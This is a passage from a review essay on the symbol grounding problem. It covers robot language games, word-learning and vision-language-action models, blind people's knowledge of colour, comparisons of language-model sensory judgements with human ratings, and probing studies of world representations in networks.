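1. One robot becomes the speaker at random and chooses a sample as its topic, say the red one.
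2. The speaker looks for a colour category that includes the topic but none of the other samples. A category is a region around a typical colour. If the speaker has no suitable category, it creates one.
3. The speaker says its word for that category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the word, checks which sample fits its own category for that word, and points to it.
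5. If the hearer has pointed to the topic, both robots strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that didn't know the word uses the feedback to guess its meaning.

The robots begin with no colour categories and no words. Suppose half of them come to call red "wabado" and the other half call it "bolima". If "wabado" succeeds slightly more often, the robots will use it more, which makes it succeed even more often, until "bolima" disappears. Steels found that a population of 20 agents eventually succeeded in nearly every game. Their colour categories also became more alike, though never identical. Agents that practised telling colours apart but never talked about them ended up with more varied categories, so talking had helped align the agents' categories.

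Steels concludes from such experiments that the symbol grounding problem is solved. He limits this claim to words that a perceptual test could settle, and accepts that "serendipity" and "holy water" will never be grounded in perception. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* identifies another gap, between signs that go with particular things and symbols that also have relations to one another. "Wabado" goes with red things, but the robots in the colour game can't use it to define another word, whereas Cangelosi's networks could do this with "horse".

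### Meaning put in by the designers

Three years before Steels's chapter appeared, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* and rejected all of them, using a test they call the *zero semantical commitment condition*. Under this condition, a system may not start with any meanings built in, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside. The system may have senses, memory and learning procedures, as long as these do not contain meanings.

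Harnad's proposal fails this test because a network that learns "horse" from feedback gets its categories from whoever gives the feedback. Taddeo and Floridi think that networks that look for patterns without such feedback fail too, since someone has to choose their built-in biases and check whether the patterns make sense. They apply the test to goals as well. Ron Sun's CLARION, which they discuss, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, but its programmer decided what counted as success. They regard this as meaning brought in from outside. They say the same of simulated evolution, where a programmer writes the formula for fitness, so the foragers fail this test too.

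Taddeo and Floridi's reasoning gives a mixed result for Steels's colour game:

| Part of the game | Where it came from | Does the condition allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour categories | the robots | yes |
| Words and their links to the categories | the robots | yes |
| Cameras and learning rules | the designers | yes |
| Pointing to pick out a sample | the designers | probably not |
| The aim of identifying the speaker's topic | the designers | no |

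A pointing arm is already a sign for whatever it is aimed at, and the robots' designers gave them a script for pointing before they had any words. Because the robots build their colour words on this sign, they do not strictly meet the condition, although they come much closer to it than any network that learns from labels.

It is less clear that a grounded system has to meet the condition. Babies are born with drives and, on Harnad's view, perhaps a few categories. Taddeo and Floridi ban built-in meanings whether an engineer or evolution put them there, so an inborn human category would also break the condition. The condition also seems too strict about training, since it would count against the sniffer dog, which learned from a trainer. Taddeo and Floridi accept that engineers could build a machine whose symbols are grounded "somehow", but they want to know how the machine could ground them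 by itself.

The condition is therefore more useful for checking whether a theory explains where meaning comes from or takes some of it for granted, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether a particular robot's words are grounded. Steels, for example, explains how a group can develop a set of colour words from pointing and a shared aim, but he leaves open how the pointing and the aim could have arisen.

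### Learning words from people

Many other researchers taught machines human words instead of requiring them to invent their own language. One of the simplest methods trains a separate classifier for each word. Kennington and Schlangen (2025) review a decade of work on this method in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*. When someone refers to an object as "the red box", the object's visual features become a positive example for all three words. Objects that nobody described with those words serve as negative examples. Each classifier learns to estimate the probability that its word fits a new object.

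To find a red box on a table, the system multiplies the probabilities for the words. With made-up numbers, and leaving out "the":

| Object | "red" | "box" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Red ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Blue box | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Kennington and Schlangen report that a robot using this method could often learn a word from a single use, given several camera frames of the object. But the method learns each word more or less independently of the others, which they acknowledge makes it hard to combine words in a principled way. Multiplication lets the system pick the right object for "red box", but it would go wrong for "fake diamond", since a fake diamond is not a diamond.

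Learning from labelled objects gives a system no reason to act on them. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Karl Moritz Hermann, Felix Hill and colleagues (2017) trained agents to follow instructions. An agent began without knowing any of the words. It saw a simulated room in first person and was told to pick up a certain object, with a reward for the right object and a penalty for the wrong one. With reward alone, it learned nothing even after millions of attempts. It succeeded once the researchers also trained it to predict what it would see next and which words went with a scene. It could then follow instructions that combined familiar colours and shapes in new ways, and it learned new words faster when it already knew some. The rooms and instructions were much simpler than those later systems can handle.

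In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on the head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar representations to a video frame and an utterance from the same moment, and dissimilar ones to mismatched pairs. In the main test, it had to choose which of four pictures from the child's recordings matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers scrambled which utterance went with which frame during training, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The network trained on the original pairs was also tested on photographs of separate objects against a plain background, covering 64 words, and was right 34.7% of the time.

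This counts against the view that a child could learn such words only with specialised inborn knowledge about word meanings, because a general learning method partly succeeded with a small fraction of what one child saw and heard. The result does not show that the child learned the same way. The network received written transcripts with the words already separated, while a baby hears continuous sound. The child could also pick things up and follow an adult's gaze, and learned far more than the names of visible things.

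### Turning instructions into movement

A *vision-language-action model* is a single network that takes in an instruction and camera images and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a language model trained on text, connect it to a network that processes images, and train the combination on pictures with text from the web. They then train it on recordings of robots, most of them controlled by people. Each recording pairs an instruction and camera images with the robot's movements.

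Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) treats these movements as another kind of text. It describes each step with eight numbers, which specify whether to stop, how far to move and rotate the hand in three dimensions, and how far to open the gripper. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals and outputs the numbers as tokens, as it does words. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the model produces the next step. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had no comparable training on web data.

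π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence published in 2025, works in two stages. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a smaller one for itself, such as "pick up the pillow". It then generates about a second of movement at a time. Physical Intelligence tested it in homes that were not in its training data. A version trained on data from about 100 homes did almost as well there as one that had also trained in the test homes. These were the company's own tests, on a limited range of household chores.

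Training on text and web images mainly contributes knowledge about what things are. RT-2 could choose a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, and could pick out an energy drink for someone who was tired, although its robot recordings contained no such requests. Google DeepMind's researchers found that web data gave RT-2 new ways of using movements it had learned from the recordings, but no new physical skills. Physical Intelligence also found that without web data in its training, π0.5 was worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data. Both models resemble, on a far larger scale, the networks that learned "symmetric" through other words and then applied it to pictures.

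Kennington and Schlangen doubt that combining text and images in this way grounds the words. They note that in most such models the initial vector for "red" comes from training on text alone, so it contains nothing about how red looks. This is a fair point about that vector, but later layers combine it with information from the camera. If a robot reliably reaches for the red block wherever it lies, something in those layers must connect the word with the colour.

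Training on robot data also partly answers Coelho Mollo and Millière's criticism that in SayCan, nothing that happened to the robot ever changed the language model. In a vision-language-action model, the robot recordings can change the language part too. But this training mostly rewards the model for copying the operator's movements, whether or not the cup ends up on the shelf. Successful outcomes shape the model mainly because operators usually get the cup there, so the standard of success still comes largely from people.

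### Whether a body is necessary

Steels thought grounding required a physical body with sensors. In the discussion after his talk, Lawrence Shapiro objected that people could play the colour game sitting around a table. Steels replied that they would still need eyes and gestures. He added that languages have expressions such as "your left" and "my left" because speakers have bodies in different places.

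Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, separate two claims that often go together. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols. They then argue as follows:

1. Anything that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent.
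2. Prediction is possible without grounding, but the other three abilities require it. A system needs something outside its symbols to determine which states are better and what its actions change.
3. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide this.
4. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is a software agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It might sell code fixes, build small programs and track which kind of work pays best. A person would help with steps such as proving that a customer is human, but the agent would have to come up with all the ideas. The example makes it plausible that complicated, purposeful behaviour doesn't need a body, though Ma and Narayanan concede that having one may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive grasp of physics.

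Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence requires grounding is weaker. A chess program can learn to prefer positions that lead to wins more often, even though none of its symbols are about anything beyond the game. They could reply that the rules of chess are an environment outside the symbols, but then almost any feedback would count as grounding. That is much less than Harnad required when he asked how a symbol could be about horses. Their argument would support the more modest conclusion that intelligence requires feedback.

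Their account of motivation has a similar gap. They describe motivation as a push towards states with higher value, and they accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent. In the machines described here, the values came from a fitness formula, the script of a game, a reward or someone's instruction. A later section covers agents that set their own goals in language. When RT-2 fetches an energy drink for someone who is tired, it uses a human concept to choose the can, but the task comes from the instruction. If someone asked it for the drink most likely to ruin a tired person's sleep, it could use the same knowledge to choose the same can.

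## What blind people and text-trained models know about the senses

If words get their meaning through the senses, as Harnad held, a learner that lacks a sense should be missing some of what other people know. People blind from birth have language but no experience of colour. A text-trained model is a more extreme case because it has language but no senses at all, while blind people can still touch and hear things. Psychologists have asked both similar questions and compared their answers with those of sighted people.

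### Colour and appearance without sight

Blind people know much more about colour than John Locke supposed. He thought a blind person could learn the sentence "marigolds are yellow" and still believe that "yellow" described how marigolds feel. Adults blind from birth know that red and orange resemble each other and differ from blue and green. Some also share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, although *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found it weaker in early blind people than in sighted people.

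Blind people's knowledge of particular things is patchier. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean that the groups had the same pattern and 0 that their patterns were unrelated. Sighted people made a pile of white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) and a pile of pink ones (pig, flamingo), but no such groups appeared among the blind participants.

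Group averages overstate the agreement for any one person. A typical blind participant's colour piles correlated only 0.12 with the sighted group's, compared with 0.53 for a typical sighted participant. In another task, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

Kim and colleagues investigated how blind people had learned what they knew. Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour, although colour was the easiest to describe and shape the hardest. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description by how briefly and consistently sighted people labelled their own piles. If blind people had learned from what sighted people told them, the two groups should have agreed most about whatever was easiest to put into words.

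They concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More blind than sighted participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which fish generally have but which are too fine to see easily on sharks.

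People may seldom mention a colour even if it is easy to describe, which would weaken the argument against learning from descriptions. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. In a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that the way sighted people talk gives blind people little help with the colours of animals. Locke's explanation also remains possible. Blind people know roundness by touch, but when they hear that polar bears are white, they have no experience of white to connect with the word.

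### Inferring colour from purpose

Later studies tested what people can work out about colour by reasoning. According to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), blind people understand as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. The study it describes, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), also found that both groups think two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Colour helps a stop sign do its job, unlike a car. Blind people can understand this without knowing what colour a particular thing is. In this line of research, only about half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did.

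In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Having many colours served the purpose of only one object in each pair. Blind people's estimates correlated 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The blind group's estimates also correlated 0.82 with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

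These findings count against the idea that a person without sight can only memorise facts about colour, but they don't show that language alone would be enough to understand it. A blind person has handled books, eaten candy and wanted someone's attention. In Harnad's terms, such a person has many directly grounded words from which to build an indirect understanding of colour.

### Comparing similarities

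Kim and colleagues compared blind and sighted people's knowledge by looking at which animals each group put together, so they did not have to compare the groups' experiences. *Representational similarity analysis* applies this idea to any two systems. A researcher chooses a set of items, measures how different each pair is within each system, and correlates the two lists of differences. One system can be a person and the other a neural network, even though nothing inside them can be compared directly.

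Suppose people rate how different three colours look, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the model, the researcher uses the distances between its vectors for the three colour words. With invented numbers:

| Pair | People | Model | Model with the vectors for "red" and "yellow" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| orange–yellow | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| red–yellow | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The scales differ, but in both lists the first two pairs tie and the third is larger. The rank correlation is therefore 1, since it depends only on the order of the numbers. Swapping the vectors for "red" and "yellow" leaves it at 1, because both are equally far from "orange". A learner that called lemons red and tomatoes yellow could therefore get a perfect score on this test. Similarly, if colours were spaced evenly around a wheel and each word moved one place round, every distance between words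 would stay the same. Matching relations therefore need not determine which colour a word or an internal state is about.

Real colours are less regular than this. If people rated red and orange as 1 apart and orange and yellow as 3 apart, a model with distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 would again match them perfectly. But exchanging "red" and "yellow" would now reduce the rank correlation to 0.5. In a large and irregular structure, nearly every exchange would lower the correlation. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in relations. But a researcher still decided at the start to pair the model's "red" with people's red, and a high correlation doesn't show that anything in the model makes that connection.

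Text carries some of this structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour words in text-trained models with distances in a colour space based on human vision. The two corresponded better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than cool.

A few examples could then fix what the relations leave open. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping language models to grounded conceptual spaces*, gave text-trained models small grids written in characters, with one position marked, and showed them which grids went with a word such as "left". They then tested related words such as "right". For colours, they used codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue light. Small models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could also apply some words that had not appeared in its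 examples. This suggests that it had already learned how the words relate and needed only a few examples to link them to the grids and codes. However, the grids and codes were also text, so to connect "red" with red things, the model would need a camera or something similar to produce the codes.

### Judging sounds, tastes and colours from descriptions

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked three OpenAI models how similar pairs of sounds, colours and flavours were. The models received written descriptions, such as the frequency of a tone or a colour code, along with three examples of human ratings. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 had also learned from images. For each kind of judgement, the table gives the highest correlation with people in Marjieh and colleagues' main test:

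| Judgement | Items | Correlation | Model | Trained on images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 | yes |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 | no |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 | yes |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 | yes |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 | no |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 | no |

Marjieh and colleagues themselves collected the human ratings of pitch, from 55 people, and of consonants, from 64. A model could hardly have done much better than the correlation of 0.57 for consonants, because people did not agree closely with each other. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves correlated 0.63. For pitch, loudness and colour, all three models had correlations above 0.6, including the two that had never received an image.

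A model could compare colour codes by arithmetic without knowing anything about how colours look, so Marjieh and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the names of the colours. The names produced a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for images of the colours. The correlation was still 0.53 when they replaced each colour with words that people associated with it. GPT-4 also improved on the average of the other two models by about as much for pitch as for colour. Because images contain no sound, the researchers concluded that GPT-4's better training on text probably explained the gain.

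For pitch, the models could rely on what people have written about music. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the higher note has twice the frequency of the lower. GPT-4 also rated such pairs as especially similar, and usually mentioned octaves when it explained its ratings. Someone deaf from birth could learn the same rule from a textbook and give good answers. The correlation with human ratings shows that text contains the rule and that the model can apply it, but not that the model has anything like the experience of hearing an octave.

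Hauptman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questions about colourful objects that they had put to blind and sighted people. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with each group's, lower than the correlation between the two groups. Like people, it gave more colours to objects for which colour served a purpose. When asked to explain its estimate for an instruction manual, it referred to manuals it had "seen". It may have been repeating how sighted people talk, so its explanations are weak evidence of how it reached its answers.

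Sources disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues say it was, while Marjieh and colleagues count it among the models that had learned from images. This version accepted only text from users, but it could still have learned from images in training. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of what text alone can teach than those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Text can also mislead smaller models. Hauptman and colleagues cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), in which some models gave green as the colour of a banana. People mention an object's colour more often when it is unusual, so a learner that simply counts words will get typical colours wrong. This gives some support to Ostarek and colleagues' point about how little blind people can learn from the way sighted people talk. Larger models seem to overcome the problem, and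 GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks.

### Where models and people diverge

The largest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers 4,442 words. It uses existing ratings from 829 people for one set of questions and 3,500 for another. Six of the 18 questions asked how much people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body. Five asked how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or legs. The other seven did not ask directly about the senses or movement. They asked, for example, how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, or how easy it is to imagine.

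Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and compared their answers with those of individual people. The table shows on how many questions they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

| Model | Trained on images? | Other questions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
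| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, because comparing ratings one question at a time can miss how a concept's features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. They treated each word's six sensory ratings as one vector, measured the distances between words, and compared each model's distances with each person's. They did the same for movement and for the other questions. In OpenAI's two models, agreement with people was slightly lower for the senses than for the other questions, but much lower for movement. In Google's two models, PaLM and Gemini, agreement was much lower for both the senses and movement.

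This is roughly what Harnad would predict, but it is less clear how much images help. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared word ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with average human ratings. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, both models had correlations above 0.90. For how much people experience something by sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 in GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in GPT-4. GPT-4 generally improved most on the questions most closely related to vision, which Xu and colleagues attributed to its training on images.

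Marjieh and colleagues compared the same two models and found no special gain for colour. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, few of which OpenAI has made public. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on sight than on questions where it already scored above 0.90. Gemini had learned from images too, but it did not match people on any of the sensory questions. A fair test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with images and one without.

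Some of the gap may come from how researchers ask the questions. A model might have learned what a rose smells like to people, as far as words can convey it, and still use the rating scale differently than people do. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning on some of the human sensory and motor ratings made models substantially better at producing such ratings. That training could have taught the models how to use the scale, or given them new information about the senses, since the ratings came from people with bodies, or both.

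Models can also do well on one task but differ from people on another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people freely list the properties of abstract concepts. It found a large and consistent gap between people and the 21 models tested, although related studies had found that models can approximate people's ratings of words for emotion and the senses. A rating question specifies which aspect of the concept to consider, whereas a free list also depends on what comes to mind. Similarly, even blind people who can name an object's usual colour are less likely than sighted people to consider it when judging how similar objects are.

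### Do vision and language models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way, whatever kind of data they learn from. Pictures and text both depend on the same world, so a network that gets better at predicting either should come closer to a shared model of that world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

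Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence on vision and language from pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it and the captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's own caption, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models but only reached about 0.16, where 1 would mean the same neighbours every time. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with much still to explain.

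Xu and colleagues' results suggest that any such convergence was incomplete, since the two text-trained models fell short on every sensory question. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which predicts where larger and better models are heading. *The Grounding Gap* is stronger evidence against the expectation that progress will make models more like people, because many of its models were much newer. But it tested abstract concepts and compared models with people, while Huh and colleagues compared models with each other. Two networks could converge on a structure that differs from the human one.

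In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Xie and Alanwar accept the evidence of convergence but draw a narrower conclusion. They compare language to a community's shared codebook. Text contains the codes and the relations among them, so a model can learn from text which entries are similar and how they combine. But the content of an entry comes from the receiver's senses, and a model without senses can only infer it from neighbouring entries. Xie and Alanwar also cite evidence that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions that people make.

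Blind people's knowledge of animals had a similar pattern. They agreed with sighted people about broad groups such as birds and sea animals, but less about the differences within a group. A single correlation across all the animals can hide this weaker agreement within groups. Thirty animals make 435 pairs, many of them between animals as different as a crow and a dolphin. A learner that knows only which animals are birds, fish or land mammals will get most of those pairs right, and may therefore show a high correlation without knowing that a bear is bigger than a cow. Similarity data are more informative when researchers also report the agreement within each group.

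A stricter test of the convergence hypothesis would require a procedure to match captions to pictures without being given any correct pairs. If it could do this from the structures of the two networks alone, the relations among words must be irregular enough to rule out most ways of exchanging or rotating them. That would answer much of the objection from inverted colours. It would not show that the language model makes the match itself, because the procedure would have access to both networks and the language model only to its own.

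## What measurements inside networks show about grounding

A model's answers about colours or sounds show what it can produce, but not how. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that text-trained models can refer requires a model to have and use internal states that carry information about the world. Researchers use probes to look for this information and causal interventions to test whether the network uses it.

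### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. To test whether a language model has information about latitude, for example, a researcher can give it the names of several thousand places and record the activity of the units in one layer for each name. She then trains the probe on most of the places to predict latitude from the activity and tests it on the rest, without changing the model itself.

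The simplest probes are linear, which means that they multiply each unit's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. With two units and invented numbers, the trained probe might be

latitude = 40 + 10 × (unit 1) − 5 × (unit 2).

If "Paris" produces activities of 1.2 and 0.6, the probe gives a latitude of 49 degrees. If "Cairo" produces −0.8 and 0.4, it gives 30 degrees. Both are close to the cities' actual latitudes.

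If a probe can predict the latitude of new places, the model's activity carries information about latitude, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, a list of chess moves determines the position on the board, so a probe could in principle work out the position from activity that stored only the moves. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and see how much better it does on the trained network.

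In a causal intervention, the researcher changes the activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Here she could raise unit 1 by 2 when the model processes "Cairo", so that the probe gives 50 degrees, and then ask the model about winters in Cairo. If the model describes snow, it probably uses this information about latitude. If its answer stays the same, the probe may have found something that the model doesn't use, at least for that question.

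### A network trained on Othello moves

The Othello network that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite is an early example of both methods. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. A token such as "E6" records where a disc went, but not its colour or which other discs changed colour.

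The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any of the network's eight layers:

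| Probe | Network with random weights | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The nonlinear probe did much worse on the untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from a record of the moves.

To intervene, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading for it changed, for instance from white to black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both wrong and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so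 the network can't have memorised what to do in those positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network represents the board linearly, although Li and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that it did not. Their linear probes worked when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the same activity stands for a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next, and a linear probe with fixed weights cannot read colour from it. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

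*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes the interventions to confirm that the representation plays a causal role. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned very similar features of the board, so the original result probably did not depend on one network's design. However, an Othello transcript fully determines the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

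### Maps of place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are and when things happened. They gave Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines. They measured the probes' accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places, 0.84 for years of death, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headlines. It was only 0.36 for buildings and other places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

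A probe could draw such a map even if the model only kept track of which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then tested it on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out raised the average from 7% to 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents space, since the model might instead group places by region.

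Their evidence that the models use this information is weaker. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a single unit whose activity followed release dates. They gave the model an unfinished sentence saying that a well-known work "was written in 19" and fixed the unit's activity at different values. The model's most likely next digit changed for every work they tried. This is a causal effect, but only on one kind of sentence, and for dates rather than places. *More than Correlation* (2023) also recovered the coordinates of cities from two other language models, and treats a probe trained on distances over the globe as more conclusive evidence of a spatial model. But changing what the probe predicts can't show whether the model uses the information.

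Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the map is already present in the company that words keep. A *static word vector* summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. It is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's data:

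| Input to the probe | R² for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

Llama-2 did much better, but mainly at getting the right country and century. Neither the static vectors nor the language models were good at ordering places within a country. Part of Llama-2's advantage came from distinguishing between people and places that share a name. When Barenholtz used a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, so that Washington the state and Washington the president had different vectors, these vectors predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama-2 model did.

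The same problem affects concepts closer to human welfare, such as pain. Other researchers had used the activity inside 25 language models to detect whether a sentence describes pain. Barenholtz found that static vectors could also separate such sentences from closely matched ones about fear, sadness and other states. When one sentence of each kind was compared, the one about pain scored higher in 85–88% of cases. A successful probe for pain is therefore weak evidence that a model has a concept of pain beyond the words that go with it. Some interventions on such states had changed the models' behaviour, but Barenholtz did not test interventions.

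Statistics about words depend on the world, though Barenholtz's result is sometimes taken to show that models have "only" such statistics. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same holds for words for times. The paper proves that, for simple word vectors, this pattern is enough to produce curved maps and timelines, and it finds similar shapes in larger models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also found curved structures for time and space in Llama-2. Town names occur together in text because the towns are near each other, so word statistics carry information about geography in the sense that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Barenholtz's comparison does undermine a different claim, that a successful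 probe shows the network has built a map and uses it.

### Good predictions without the rules

A network might use information about the world for its training task without having learned the rules behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and could also be applied to other problems, such as calculating the force between two bodies.

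Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, on the idea that a network that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The correct law is

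F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. One of the formulas they found was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same search gave the correct law when they applied it to a simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

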